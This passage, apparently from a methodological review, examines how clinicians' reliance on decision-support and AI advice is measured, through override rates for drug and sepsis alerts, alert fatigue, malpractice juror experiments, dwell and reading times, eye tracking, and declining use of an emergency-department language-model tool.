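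The wider interval includes −0.24, the equivalent of the dermatologists' correlation between trust and weight of advice. The sign is reversed because doctors who follow the AI more closely end up at a smaller distance from it. The two studies' results may therefore be consistent. A study needs about 134 people for an 80 percent chance of detecting a correlation of 0.24, and with 86 it can reliably detect only correlations of about 0.3 or more.

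The significance threshold can also mislead in the other direction. The same paper reports that years of experience had no significant association with adherence, but the p value for the vasopressor was 0.047, just under the usual cutoff. The correlation was −0.086, too close to the −0.074 for enthusiasm to justify treating only one of them as an association.

To show that trust has practically no relation to reliance, researchers would have to decide in advance what size of correlation is too small to matter, and then collect enough data to exclude anything larger. If they set the limit at 0.1, they would need about 390 clinicians even if the observed correlation were exactly zero. None of the studies of clinicians in this section had that many.

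A near-zero correlation between trust and final accuracy would be even harder to interpret, because trust can change decisions in ways that cancel out. The average dermatologist had 6.2 chances to correct a mistake by following the AI and 2.6 chances to abandon a right answer by following it. The regression estimates imply that an extra point of trust would lead to about 0.3 more corrected mistakes and 0.2 more abandoned right answers, a net gain of roughly 0.1 correct answers out of 24 lesions. With a less accurate AI, the gains and losses could cancel out. Trusting dermatologists would then be as accurate overall as skeptical ones, but they would make more of the AI's mistakes and fewer of their own.

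## Override and dismissal rates in hospital systems

Hospital logs contain far more decisions than any experiment, and the decisions concern real patients. The usual summary is the override rate, the share of alerts that clinicians act against. A high rate could mean that clinicians ignore good advice or that most of the advice was poor. The rate also depends on how the hospital calculates it.

### What counts as an override

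According to *Strategies for Embedding Prediction Models in Clinical Decision‑Making Workflows*, the most common kind of alert in real deployments is a pop-up that the clinician must acknowledge before going on. The required click nearly always leaves a response in the log. Other software shows a line of text beside the order and requires no response, so the hospital has to infer an override from what happens to the order.

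Park, Chae and colleagues (2022), in *Appropriateness of Alerts and Physicians' Responses With a Medication-Related Clinical Decision Support*, studied passive drug alerts in the emergency department of a large hospital in Seoul. In an earlier study, the team had counted an override whenever the log recorded no change to the order, and found a rate of 61.9 percent. For the new study, they also read the patients' records and found that many physicians had dropped an order after an alert and later entered it again. When they counted an identical prescription for the same patient within 48 hours as an override, the rate was 92.9 percent.

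The new rule explains only part of the difference. The team had also chosen 20 alerts that physicians often overrode, and the hospital had changed the supplier of its alert rules since the earlier study. A better comparison uses only the 382 alerts in the new sample. Of these, 200 (52 percent) counted as overrides in the log alone, and 355 did in the record review. At least 155 of the 182 alerts that physicians seemed to have accepted were therefore overrides under the 48-hour rule. But the rule can overcount overrides, because a physician may have good reason to order the original dose the next day if a patient's kidneys recover overnight.

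The override rate also depends on whether a hospital counts alerts, prescriptions or patients. Alsaidan, Portlock and colleagues (2022), in *Retrospective descriptive assessment of clinical decision support medication-related alerts*, examined more than 4.4 million drug alerts from two hospitals in Riyadh, where doctors overrode 95.2 percent. Warnings about duplicate drugs made up 80 percent of the total. A doctor there who prescribes nine milligrams of warfarin has to combine tablets of different strengths, which the software may treat as duplicates and flag with several alerts. If a doctor overrides three alerts on one prescription and accepts one alert on another, the override rate is 75 percent per alert but 50 percent per prescription.

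When a log counts every alert, repeated alerts can turn one decision into a long series of overrides. A physician told Henry and colleagues that the sepsis alert used before TREWS prompted for the same blood test whenever someone opened the chart, even after the physician had ruled out sepsis.

### Published rates for medication alerts

Poly, Islam and colleagues (2020), in *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry*, reviewed 23 studies and found override rates of 46.2 to 96.2 percent. In many of the studies, pharmacists or physicians read a sample of patient records and judged whether each override was appropriate, for example because the patient had already taken the two drugs together without harm. Across these studies, they judged 29.4 to 100 percent of overrides appropriate. The lowest figure comes from a study of alerts about kidney function and the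 highest from drug-allergy alerts in outpatients, so the range partly reflects differences between kinds of alert.

In one of the largest studies in the review by Poly and colleagues, by Nanji and colleagues, clinicians overrode 82,889 of 157,483 alerts, or 53 percent. About half of the overrides were appropriate, according to HealthExec's *Study: Providers override half of CDS alerts*. The share judged appropriate varied widely by alert type. According to the review, clinicians overrode 77.4 percent of allergy alerts and 78.0 percent of kidney alerts, but reviewers judged 92 percent of the allergy overrides appropriate and only 12 percent of the kidney overrides.

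Newer work on drug interactions has not narrowed the range. O'Sullivan, Starkey and Pirmohamed (2025), in *Exploring Alert Fatigue, Mitigation Strategies, and Enhancing Drug-Drug Interaction Alert Acceptance*, reviewed 44 studies and estimated an average override rate of 79.8 percent (confidence interval 73.0 to 86.7). The share of inappropriate overrides ranged from 3.2 percent to more than 90 percent. Only five of the studies examined patient outcomes, so most of the evidence about harm depends on reviewers' judgment.

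Differences between reviewers may account for much of the variation in how many overrides are judged appropriate. In two studies from the 2020 review that covered the same three years, clinicians overrode about 60 percent of drug-interaction alerts. Reviewers judged 12 percent of these overrides appropriate in one study and 68 percent in the other. The clinicians may have behaved differently, but stricter criteria in the first study could produce the same gap.

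Studies also define "appropriate alert" differently. In Riyadh, pharmacists called an alert appropriate if it had appeared in accordance with its own rules, and 80 percent of the 307 alerts they checked met that standard. They also judged 79 percent of the overrides of those alerts appropriate, which is possible because an alert can follow its rules and still be wrong for the patient. The Seoul team called an alert appropriate if it suited the patient's condition and had helped the physician, and only 7.3 percent met that standard. The Seoul reviewers often disagreed about whether the physician had responded appropriately, with a kappa of 0.28 on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The studies in the 2020 review reported values from 0.79 to 0.97.

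### Two doctors with the same override rate

A short formula shows why the override rate cannot measure clinicians' judgment. Call an alert warranted if the right response is to follow it. Let p be the share of alerts that are warranted, h the share of warranted alerts that the clinician accepts, and f the share of unwarranted alerts that the clinician accepts. Accepted alerts then make up p·h + (1 − p)·f of the total, and the rest are overrides:

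Override rate = 1 − [p·h + (1 − p)·f]

The table applies the formula to two invented doctors who each receive 1,000 alerts.

| | Careful doctor | Inattentive doctor |
|---|---|---|
| Share of alerts that are warranted (p) | 0.10 | 0.50 |
| Warranted alerts accepted (h) | 0.90 | 0.15 |
| Unwarranted alerts accepted (f) | 0.02 | 0.066 |
| Warranted alerts overridden | 10 | 425 |
| Unwarranted alerts overridden | 882 | 467 |
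| Override rate | 89% | 89% |

A hospital would find the same override rate for both doctors, even though the careful one, using a poor system, misses 10 useful warnings and the inattentive one, using a much better system, misses 425.

Reviewing the overrides would help in this case, because 99 percent of the careful doctor's overrides are appropriate and only 52 percent of the inattentive doctor's are. But the share of appropriate overrides also depends on p. If someone dismissed all of the careful doctor's 1,000 alerts without reading them, 90 percent of those overrides would still be appropriate.

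Most reviews check only overrides, so they leave h unknown. They do put a ceiling on it. If O is the override rate and A is the share of overrides that are appropriate, inappropriate overrides make up O × (1 − A) of all alerts. The most favorable assumption is that every accepted alert was warranted, which gives:

Highest possible h = (1 − O) / [(1 − O) + O × (1 − A)]

Here is what the formula gives for four kinds of alert in the study by Nanji and colleagues, if the reviewed overrides were typical.

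| Alert | Overridden | Overrides judged appropriate | Warranted alerts accepted, at most |
|---|---|---|---|
| Duplicate drug | 28.6% | 82% | 93% |
| Patient allergy | 77.4% | 92% | 78% |
| Drug interaction | 60.2% | 12% | 43% |
| Kidney function | 78.0% | 12% | 24% |

Clinicians overrode interaction alerts less often than allergy alerts, but by the reviewers' criteria they failed to follow more than half of the interaction alerts they should have followed. A hospital that looked only at override rates would have focused on the allergy alerts.

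The same calculation shows that prescribers with similar shares of appropriate overrides can differ in how often they override alerts inappropriately. *Understanding physicians’ behavior toward alerts about nephrotoxic medications in outpatients* (Cho, Slight and colleagues, 2014) compared the 25 prescribers who most often overrode kidney alerts with other prescribers. The frequent overriders overrode 95.0 percent of alerts and the others 78.9 percent. Reviewers judged 28.4 percent of the frequent overriders’ overrides appropriate, and 31.6 percent of the others’. For every 100 alerts, the frequent overriders therefore made about 68 inappropriate overrides and the others about 54. The frequent overriders accepted at most 7 percent of the warranted alerts, and the others at most 28 percent.

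### Alert fatigue

The usual explanation for high override rates is alert fatigue, the idea that clinicians who see too many irrelevant alerts stop paying attention to the important ones. In *Alert fatigue measurement in clinical decision support*, Ray, Wilson and colleagues (2026) looked for a way to measure alert fatigue in 22 systematic reviews. Only one review gave a definition that researchers could apply, and it used the number of alerts as a proxy. Ten of the 22 reported override rates, but only three reported whether the overrides were appropriate.

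Ray and colleagues argue that a high override rate does not prove alert fatigue. Tired clinicians who dismiss everything should override all types of alert at similar rates. Nanji and colleagues found that rates varied widely by type, so clinicians may have been reading the alerts but underestimating the danger of drug interactions. If so, reducing the number of interaction alerts might do little good, but explaining their severity better might help.

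One proposed definition of alert fatigue is a sustained fall in the rate of appropriate responses from an established baseline, after allowing for other influences. An appropriate response can be an acceptance or an override, depending on the alert. The definition is untested, and it could miss fatigue when most alerts are irrelevant, as they were in the Seoul data. Physicians there responded appropriately to 353 of 382 alerts (92.4 percent), almost entirely by overriding irrelevant ones. They accepted only 13 of the 28 relevant alerts. If they had ignored every alert, their rate would have risen slightly, to 92.7 percent, because 354 of the alerts were irrelevant. When most alerts are irrelevant, a hospital that wants to detect fatigue needs to track responses to the relevant ones separately.

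### Sepsis alerts that clinicians ignore, dismiss or act on

Machine-learning alerts add a further difficulty because clinicians can ignore them, answer them, or answer them and then do something else. Henry and colleagues note that clinicians typically respond to only 6 to 45 percent of alerts from such systems unless the hospital assigns dedicated staff. Clinicians responded to TREWS much more often, entering an evaluation for 89 percent of the 31,591 patient encounters it flagged over two years at five hospitals.

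That figure measures engagement, not agreement. Of the 28,243 encounters they evaluated, clinicians confirmed sepsis in 10,644 and dismissed the alert in 17,599. The "override rate" could therefore be any of these:

| Rule | Override rate for TREWS |
|---|---|
| No evaluation entered | 11% |
| Alert dismissed, as a share of all alerts | 56% |
| Alert dismissed, as a share of evaluated alerts | 62% |
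| Anything except confirmation | 66% |

The 11 percent without an evaluation could include clinicians who never noticed the icon, who opened the page and left it, or who started treatment without it. The published counts do not separate these groups.

The formula can be applied to a real system because the researchers later determined which patients had sepsis. By their criteria, 8,033 of the flagged encounters involved sepsis, so p was about 0.25. Clinicians confirmed 5,388 of these (h = 0.67) and 5,256 of the other 23,558 (f = 0.22). These rates give a d′ of about 1.2, so clinicians distinguished true alerts from false ones to some degree.

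These estimates could be wrong in either direction. The criteria for sepsis included orders that indicate a suspected infection, so a clinician who confirmed an alert and ordered tests made the patient more likely to count as septic, which would inflate h. But clinicians using TREWS judged whether the patient had sepsis at that moment, so one who correctly answered no would appear wrong if sepsis developed later.

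A second system, COMPOSER, sends its alerts to nurses in two emergency departments at UC San Diego. The nurse can answer that they will notify the physician immediately, that treatment or tests are already in progress, or that they suspect no infection. Boussina, Shashikumar and colleagues (2024), in *Impact of a deep learning sepsis prediction model on quality of care*, report that nurses did not answer 5.9 percent of alerts and said they would notify the physician for about 55 percent. An editorial, *Integrating artificial intelligence into healthcare systems*, describes the 5.9 percent as the share of alerts that nurses "dismissed". That figure leaves out alerts that nurses rejected by answering that they suspected no infection. Counting every alert without a promise to notify the physician as dismissed would give about 45 percent, which is too high because a nurse whose patient is already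 receiving treatment has not rejected the alert.

Both teams also checked the health record for treatment. After statistical adjustment, septic patients at the TREWS hospitals had their first antibiotic order a median of 1.85 hours sooner if clinicians confirmed the alert within three hours than if they dismissed it or left it unanswered. In an example from Boussina and colleagues, their model predicts antibiotics for an 80-year-old man with sepsis 7.7 hours after arrival if the nurse promised to notify the physician, and 14.5 hours if the nurse suspected no infection.

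These differences are weak evidence that alerts speed up care. Clinicians tend to confirm an alert when the patient is obviously infected, and they would probably treat such a patient quickly anyway. In the COMPOSER data, patients received antibiotics almost as early when the nurse reported that treatment or tests were already in progress, even though the alert could add little in those cases.

### Alert volume, workload and required reasons

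Hospitals often expect override rates to rise with the number of alerts, and some evidence supports this. Clinicians using TREWS were less likely to evaluate an alert promptly if their unit had received many alerts in the previous 24 hours. A large number of new admissions, one measure of workload, had no clear effect, so the number of alerts seems to have mattered more. COMPOSER produced only 1.65 alerts per nurse per month, which may help explain why nurses answered nearly all of them.

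Exposure to alerts can also make clinicians more responsive. Clinicians who had recently evaluated a TREWS alert were about 22 percent more likely to evaluate the next one promptly, perhaps because they knew how the page worked or because they already liked the system. In Riyadh, there were more than three alerts per inpatient drug order and fewer than one for every two outpatient orders, yet doctors overrode a slightly smaller share of the inpatient alerts (93.6 against 97.8 percent). This shows that alert volume alone cannot predict the override rate, but the two settings had different patients and different kinds of alert, so the comparison does not rule out harm from more alerts.

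Some hospitals require a reason for each override, partly to make clinicians stop and think. The Riyadh hospitals required one, but their menu included the option "no overridden reason selected", and doctors chose it for 37.7 percent of overrides. Another 43.3 percent had the reason "physician approved override", which only restates what happened. Doctors typed their own explanation for fewer than one in 200 overrides, and 68 percent of those entries were meaningless strings such as "CCCC".

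Even a more specific reason can be a poor one. In the kidney study by Cho and colleagues, prescribers most often wrote that the patient had tolerated the drug in the past, and reviewers judged only 32 percent of those overrides appropriate. Past tolerance is a poor guide because kidney function can decline while a prescription stays the same. O'Sullivan and colleagues found that "will monitor", one of the most common reasons for overriding interaction alerts, revealed little about alert fatigue. A hospital would have to check whether anyone ordered the monitoring.

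Clinicians who accept alerts only to avoid giving a reason raise both h and f, which lowers the override rate without improving their judgment. The Seoul records suggest that physicians may also clear an alert by dropping the order, then enter it again later.

### The legal risk of disagreeing with AI

Liability gives clinicians a further reason to accept advice they doubt. *Doctors who disagree with AI could face legal jeopardy* (Bettelheim, 2026) describes experiments in which mock jurors judged radiologists who had missed a serious condition. When an AI had flagged a brain bleed that left the patient with permanent damage, 72.9 percent of jurors sided with the patient. When an AI had detected a lung cancer that killed the patient, 78.7 percent sided with the plaintiff. In both cases, jurors sided with the plaintiff less often when the AI had also missed the condition.

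Bettelheim's report appeared in November 2026. Michael Bernstein of Brown University and colleagues had published the experiments, which involved more than 1,300 participants, in *NEJM AI* in June 2025, according to Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025). Bernstein argues that missing an abnormality that AI has correctly found could be legally worse for a radiologist than missing it without AI.

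In these cases the AI was right and the radiologist was wrong. The experiments did not test how jurors judge a doctor who correctly rejects a false alarm, but such a doctor would rarely be sued. Rejecting a warning therefore carries more legal risk than accepting one, because rejecting a correct warning can lead to a trial, while accepting a false one usually leads to an extra scan. A cautious radiologist could respond by following up nearly everything the AI flags, a form of defensive medicine that Bernstein names as a concern.

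Jurors were more lenient when they learned how often the AI made mistakes. *Radiologist-AI workflow can be modified to reduce the risk of medical malpractice*, a follow-up experiment with 282 participants, again used a radiologist who reached the wrong conclusion. Nearly 75 percent of jurors found that the radiologist had failed in the duty of care when the radiologist reviewed the scan once, but only 53 percent did when the radiologist reviewed it twice. These percentages may soon be out of date, since Penn State's *How AI integrated clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception* quotes Bernstein as saying that people's perception of AI is "evolving quickly along with the technology".

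These experiments studied jurors, and none measured whether fear of a lawsuit changes how often doctors override AI. Doctors also have few legal precedents to guide them. The American Medical Association was concerned enough about liability to call in November 2026 for laws to shield clinicians when AI products harm patients. If such laws passed, a hospital's override rate could change without any change to the software or to its doctors' skill.

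### When a change in the rate is a useful alarm

The override rate is most useful for comparing one alert with its own past. If the alert's rules, the patients and the counting method have stayed the same, a sudden jump means something else has changed, and a faulty alert is a likely cause. Suppose 30 percent of the warnings about a drug are warranted, and doctors accept 80 percent of those and 5 percent of the rest. The override rate is then 72.5 percent. If a software update makes the alert appear for the wrong patients and only 2 percent of the warnings are now warranted, the rate rises to 93.5 percent, although the doctors' judgment is as good as before.

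*A Systematic Approach to Screen, Identify, and Correct Malfunctioning Interruptive Alerts* describes two faulty alerts. One was meant for hospital admissions but appeared when an outpatient clinician opened the patient's record. The other appeared if a physician started checking a patient's medicines before the pharmacist had finished. Clinicians had good reason to override both, and a high override rate could have helped the hospital find the faults.

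Comparisons of override rates between hospitals are much less reliable, because the share of alerts that are correct can differ between hospitals using the same software. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* tested the second version of a widely used sepsis model, made by the records company Epic, on 227,091 hospital stays in four American health systems. The model's accuracy varied considerably between the health systems, and many of its alerts were false. If only 1 alert in 40 is correct, a clinician with perfect judgment will override 97.5 percent of them.

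An update to the software also requires a new baseline. A later version of COMPOSER, described in *Development and prospective implementation of a large language model based system*, still sends an alert whenever its risk score is above 0.75. For scores between 0.50 and 0.75, where false alarms are common, the nurse receives an alert only if a language model's review of the case lists severe sepsis among the five most likely diagnoses and indicates a suspected bacterial infection. A change like this alters the share of warranted alerts, so nurses' responses before and after it are not directly comparable.

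A decline in clinicians' attention is much harder to detect from the override rate. If h falls and nothing else changes, the rate rises by p times the fall. Suppose the careful doctor from the earlier example begins to miss half of the warranted alerts he used to accept, so h drops from 0.90 to 0.45. With p at 0.10, his override rate rises by only 4.5 percentage points, from 89.2 to 93.7 percent. At 1,000 alerts a month, chance moves the rate by about 2 points in either direction, so the hospital could notice the change. At 100 alerts a month, chance moves it by about 6 points, and the hospital would probably miss the decline.

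An override rate that pools all alerts can hide changes in how doctors respond to one type. Doctors in Riyadh overrode 11,122 drug-allergy alerts, and reviewers judged 14 of the 37 overrides they sampled inappropriate. If the sample was typical, about 4,200 of the overrides were inappropriate. But allergy alerts made up only 0.3 percent of all alerts, so if doctors had accepted every one, the hospitals' overall override rate would have fallen only from 95.2 to 94.9 percent. To notice a change in how doctors respond to allergy alerts, a hospital has to track them separately.

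A falling override rate deserves as much attention as a rising one. Suppose a well-publicized lawsuit frightens the careful doctor into accepting 20 percent of unwarranted alerts instead of 2 percent. His override rate drops from 89 to 73 percent, which a manager might welcome as better cooperation with the system. But out of every 1,000 alerts, he now follows 180 unwarranted ones instead of 18, and he catches no more real dangers than before.

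## Time to decision, visual attention and frequency of use

Process measures record how clinicians reach a decision, whereas an override rate records what they decided. The three most common process measures are how long clinicians take to respond, where they look, and how often they open an optional tool. All three could in principle reveal inattention before it harms a patient, but the results of each have several possible explanations.

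| Measure | Source of the data | Usual interpretation | Other possible causes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time from display to response (for an alert, "dwell time") | Time stamps in the software | A short time means the clinician did not read the advice, a long one means careful thought | Familiarity, a hard case, a phone call |
| Visual attention | Cameras that follow the eyes | The clinician is thinking about whatever the eyes rest on | Surprise, small print, a confusing layout |
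| Frequency of use | Log of openings, divided by the cases in which the clinician could have opened the tool | Frequent use means acceptance or trust | Workload, the mix of patients, novelty |

Even response time, the simplest of these measures, depends on when timing starts and stops. In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026), a non-medical experiment, explanations appeared word by word and timing started only after the last word, so someone who decided halfway through would have a very short response time. *Monitoring the Implementation of Tobacco Cessation Support Tools* added up the time clinicians spent postponing an alert over a whole visit, so a clinician who postpones the same alert five times, taking ten seconds each time, gets the same total as one who takes 50 seconds to postpone it once.

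A short dwell time can also mean that the alert worked. *Use of Electronic Health Record Access and Audit Logs* tracked what primary care doctors did after opening 616 alerts that did not interrupt them. After 208 (34 percent), the doctor went straight to the patient's record. This happened after 55 percent of alerts that recommended a medicine but 28 percent of those that only gave information. When doctors did not go to the record, they kept the alert on the screen for a median of 15 seconds. Judged by dwell time alone, a doctor who left the alert open while answering the phone could look more attentive than one who immediately checked the patient's test results.

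### Alerts that clinicians close within three seconds

*Evaluating the Impact of Interruptive Alerts within a Health System* (Elias, Peterson and colleagues, 2019) is the largest of these studies of dwell time. It analyzed 1.2 million pop-up alerts that 3,796 clinicians saw over 17 months at Duke University's hospitals and clinics in North Carolina. The software recorded, to a tenth of a second, when each alert appeared and when the clinician closed it. The study excluded times above ten minutes because the clinician had probably turned to something else. It also excluded drug-interaction alerts, the main subject of research on overrides, because the software could not time them accurately.

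Clinicians closed 67 percent of inpatient alerts and 39 percent of outpatient alerts in under three seconds. One common type of alert prompted clinicians for missing information, such as the patient's weight for calculating doses. Inpatient clinicians closed these alerts after a median of 2.1 seconds. The weight alert is 36 words long, which would take about nine seconds to read at four words a second. Clinicians can't have been reading such alerts in full, but someone who has seen the weight alert twenty times needs only the first few words to recognize it.

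Dwell time did not distinguish accepted alerts from cancelled ones either. Inpatient clinicians took a median of 2.2 seconds to accept an alert and 2.5 seconds to cancel one. Alerts that required a typed answer or a menu choice stayed open for 7.1 seconds, but that includes the time needed to answer. Clinicians spent longer on patient-safety alerts than on others (5.2 seconds against 2.6), which could mean they took safety alerts more seriously, but Elias and colleagues point out that these alerts were also rarer, possibly harder to interpret and more likely to require several steps.

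A new alert about uncontrolled blood pressure shows most clearly why dwell time is hard to interpret. Its median dwell time was 10 seconds in the first two months, then fell to 6 seconds and stayed there. Doctors may have learned where to find the blood pressure reading and which answer to pick, or they may have stopped thinking about the question. Either would shorten dwell time, but experienced doctors would go on accepting the warranted alerts, while inattentive ones would accept fewer of them. Elias and colleagues could not link dwell time to changes in care, so their data can't show which explanation is right.

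They nevertheless suggest that hospitals consider switching off alerts that clinicians routinely close in under two seconds. Dwell time can help list these alerts, but a hospital should check how clinicians responded before removing any. One of the hospital's best alerts might be a warning about a dangerous allergy that is so clear that doctors cancel the order within two seconds.

### Reading time and accuracy in radiology

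Radiology studies can be more informative because they often measure accuracy as well as time. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms* (Kim, Schramm and colleagues, 2025), nine radiologists in Munich searched 20 brain scans for aneurysms, which are bulges in the arteries. Each read every scan twice, once with AI and once without, at least four weeks apart. In half of the scans, the AI had marked at least one harmless structure as an aneurysm.

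With AI, the average reading time fell from 179 to 136 seconds. The three least experienced radiologists became 28 percent faster and the three most experienced 23 percent faster. Judged by time alone, the two groups benefited about equally, but their accuracy results were quite different. The least experienced readers rated 19 of the 30 falsely marked spots as certainly normal without AI, but only 7 with it. The most experienced readers gave that rating to 19 spots both times.

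With the AI, the three inexperienced readers found all of the aneurysms, up from 69 percent without it. Their specificity, the share of patients without an aneurysm whom they correctly cleared, fell from 81 to 66 percent, although a drop of that size could be chance in such a small study (p = 0.20). They also read faster with the AI, so faster reading came with both more correct detections and more acceptance of false marks.

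Radiologists with longer average reading times tended to have less experience and to give more uncertain ratings, and those who gave more uncertain ratings tended to be less accurate. Slow reading was not a sign of careful reading in this group. With nine readers, these correlations are rough, but they fit the common experience that novices take longer and still make more errors.

AI can also make radiologists slower. In *Eye tracking as a tool to quantify the effects of CAD display* (Matsumoto, Kikuchi and colleagues, 2026), three radiologists read 180 chest X-rays with and without boxes that supposedly came from an AI. On the 96 images where a box correctly marked a lesion, they took an average of 4.9 seconds longer with the boxes. Their eyes reached the lesion 1.3 seconds sooner, stayed on it 1.3 seconds longer and covered more of the lungs. All three found more of these lesions with the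 boxes. But they all read the images with boxes first, so practice may explain some of their faster reading without them.

One of the three radiologists was much faster than the others, with a median reading time of 5.2 seconds on the correctly marked images against 14.6 and 13.2. This radiologist found 99 percent of the marked lesions, the best result of the three. But on 12 images with no lesion and a misplaced box, the same radiologist was right only twice, while the slower two were right 11 and 10 times. Without boxes, the fast radiologist had been right on 7 of these images. One would expect this pattern from somebody who largely accepts what the boxes mark. The short reading times would have hinted at this but not proved it, since this radiologist was also the fastest without boxes.

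Other studies found that AI saved time without clearly improving accuracy. In *Artificial intelligence–assisted breast ultrasound*, the median reading time fell from 6.0 to 3.0 seconds and the mean from 28.0 to 9.5 seconds, with no significant change in diagnostic accuracy. A mean so far above the median indicates that a few very long readings dominate it, so reporting only means could make a few interruptions look like a large effect of AI. In *Development and evaluation of a deep incremental learning system*, four radiologists read mammograms about 20 percent faster with AI. Their average accuracy rose from 77 to 80 percent, which was not significant. The AI alone reached 90 percent, so the radiologists left most of its advantage in accuracy unused.

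### Hard cases and the clinician's own baseline

Decision times are also difficult to compare between cases, because hard cases take longer whatever the advice. In *Impact of AI on Breast Cancer Detection Rates in Mammography*, a study in Singapore, consultants working without AI spent an average of 88 seconds on mammograms with cancer and 73 seconds on those without. The AI saved radiologists 11 seconds on mammograms with cancer and 18 seconds on those without.

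In the German screening program described in *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening*, radiologists spent a median of 16 seconds on examinations that the AI had tagged as normal and 30 seconds on those it had left unclassified. They may have relaxed when they saw the tag, but the AI gives that tag to scans that look clearly normal, which radiologists would probably have read faster anyway. The researchers could not measure reading times in the group without AI, so the data do not show how much of the difference came from the tag.

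A more informative comparison asks whether the same clinician slows down when the advice is wrong:

Slowdown = the clinician's average time when the advice is wrong − the same clinician's average time when it is right

Comparing each clinician only with themselves removes differences in general speed between clinicians. The table shows three invented radiologists who each respond to 95 correct recommendations and 5 incorrect ones.

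| | Right advice | Wrong advice | Average over all 100 | Slowdown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Radiologist D | 4 seconds | 12 seconds | 4.4 seconds | 8 seconds |
| Radiologist E | 4 seconds | 4 seconds | 4.0 seconds | 0 |
| Radiologist F | 12 seconds | 12 seconds | 12.0 seconds | 0 |

Judged by average time, D and E look almost identical and F looks the most careful. Only the slowdown shows that D noticed something about the wrong recommendations. A slowdown of zero is harder to interpret, because E may accept everything unread, while F may check every recommendation thoroughly and catch all five errors without changing pace. The slowdown therefore has to be interpreted together with the decisions.

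Comparisons of how long clinicians spend on right and wrong advice also have to account for case difficulty. If an AI makes most of its mistakes on hard scans, radiologists will slow down on those scans even if they never suspect a mistake. Researchers can deal with this by giving the same case to some clinicians with right advice and to others with wrong advice. People also probably pause whenever advice contradicts what they had in mind, even when they are the ones who are wrong. The fairest test would therefore compare right and wrong advice only where the clinician initially disagreed with it.

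The radiology studies above do not make this comparison. Kim and colleagues combined the times for scans with and without false marks, and Matsumoto and colleagues limited their main analysis to correct boxes. The nearest evidence on time comes from outside medicine. In *Raising the Stakes* (2025), people who took longer over a decision were more likely to keep a right answer when given wrong advice, but also more likely to reject right advice. Longer decisions therefore went with a higher threshold for accepting advice, but not necessarily with a better ability to tell right advice from wrong. It is also unclear whether taking more time makes people skeptical or whether people who have already decided to work out their own answer need more time.

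Slowing people down does not necessarily make them more accurate. In the experiment with word-by-word explanations, people took much longer to respond when the explanation was extremely persuasive, and their times varied widely. But overall accuracy did not differ correspondingly between the kinds of explanation.

### What 19 intensive care doctors looked at

*Eye tracking insights into physician behaviour* (Nagendran, Festor and colleagues, 2024) is the closest clinical test of whether doctors respond differently to wrong advice, and it measured their gaze. It put 19 intensive care physicians through six simulated cases of sepsis in a room with a patient mannequin, a vital-signs monitor, a paper chart and a nurse played by a researcher. In each case, the physician examined the patient and chose doses of fluid and a vasopressor. A large screen then showed doses recommended by a fictional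 AI, with four kinds of explanation, and the physician could keep or change the original choice. The advice was safe in four cases and deliberately dangerous in two, with extreme over- or underdoses. Different physicians received the dangerous advice for different patients.

The physicians wore glasses with three cameras, one facing the room and two facing the eyes. Software combined the images to work out where each physician was looking, and printed codes around the room marked the edges of the screen and the other objects. The main measure was the number of fixations, moments when the eyes rest on one place. *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy* used cheaper equipment, ordinary webcams, with 50 dermatologists, and a dedicated eye tracker with another 25 to check the webcam results.

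Physicians made an average of 962 fixations on the AI screen when the advice was unsafe and 704 when it was safe, a difference of 37 percent (p = 0.002). This is good evidence that they noticed something unusual about the dangerous doses, but weaker evidence that they could recognize errors in general, because these errors were extreme and the physicians had just chosen their own doses. A correct recommendation that differed just as much from their choice might have drawn as many fixations.

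Nearly all of the extra attention went to the recommended doses. Each explanation received an average of 94 fixations with unsafe advice and 75 with safe advice, not a clear difference. Nagendran and colleagues conclude that the explanations did not appear to rescue physicians from bad advice, but they calculated that the study was too small to detect a significant difference here. The design also made a difference less likely, because each patient's explanations were identical whether the doses were safe or dangerous, so looking at them longer would not have revealed what was wrong.

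The number of fixations did not clearly correlate with how much the advice influenced the physicians, measured by weight of advice, for either drug or for safe or unsafe advice. A doctor may look at a recommendation for a long time because it persuades her or because she is working out why it is wrong, so there is no strong reason to expect doctors who look longer to follow the advice more. Nagendran and colleagues cite a spatial puzzle experiment by Cao and Huang in which people who looked more at the AI's recommendation did agree with it more often, though gaze was not related to stated trust.

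Physicians' ratings of the explanations did not correlate with their attention to them either. On a scale from 0 to 4, they rated the explanations 3.2 overall, but gave only 1.4 to the one that showed similar patients from the AI's training data. Nagendran and colleagues conclude, as they did after their prescribing study of 86 doctors, that self-reports alone are a poor way to evaluate explanations. That seems right, but attention isn't a better measure of usefulness, since readers may need only a glance at a good chart and may look for a long time at a paragraph that confuses them.

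The two null results are also imprecise. A study of 19 people has an 80 percent chance of detecting a correlation only if the true value is about 0.6 or more. Counting each of the 38 responses to unsafe advice as independent would lower that threshold to about 0.44, but responses from the same physician are not independent. Nagendran and colleagues say they cannot tell whether there was no effect or too few participants to detect one.

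The physicians' blink rates cast doubt on gaze as a measure of attention. The AI screen drew 6.5 times as much of their gaze as its size alone would predict. But people usually blink less when they concentrate, and the physicians blinked about 24 times a minute while looking at the AI's output, compared with 12 times a minute while looking at the patient, the monitor and the paper chart. This suggests that they concentrated less on the AI's output, even though it drew so much of their gaze.

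### Falling use of a language model in an emergency department

Frequency of use can be measured without special equipment, and a recent trial shows how quickly it can change. A hospital tested SHAKED, a decision support system built on several large language models, for four weeks in one of two parallel emergency units, with 1,138 patients in total. *Doctors Stop Using ED AI As Shifts Progress* (Yesil, 2026) summarizes the results, which appeared in *Nature Medicine*. Expert reviewers judged 99 of 100 sampled outputs clinically appropriate, and the researchers detected no adverse events, but the share of cases in which physicians used the tool fell from 68 to 30 percent over the study.

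Physicians also used SHAKED less as their shifts went on, with the odds of opening it falling by 28 percent (confidence interval 17 to 38) for each additional hour. Odds are the chance of opening the tool divided by the chance of not opening it, and the reduction compounds each hour. If physicians opened it for 68 percent of patients at the start of a shift, they would open it for about 60 percent after one hour, 36 percent after four and 13 percent after eight.

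Yesil attributes the decline in use over the study to shift fatigue, but the hourly effect does not explain it. Shifts in the fourth week presumably had as many late hours as shifts in the first, so fatigue should have lowered use about equally in both weeks. The decline may instead reflect fading curiosity, since many physicians will try a new tool in its first week whether or not they expect to need it. The hourly effect may also partly reflect workload, because departments can fill up during a shift, leaving physicians less time for an optional program.

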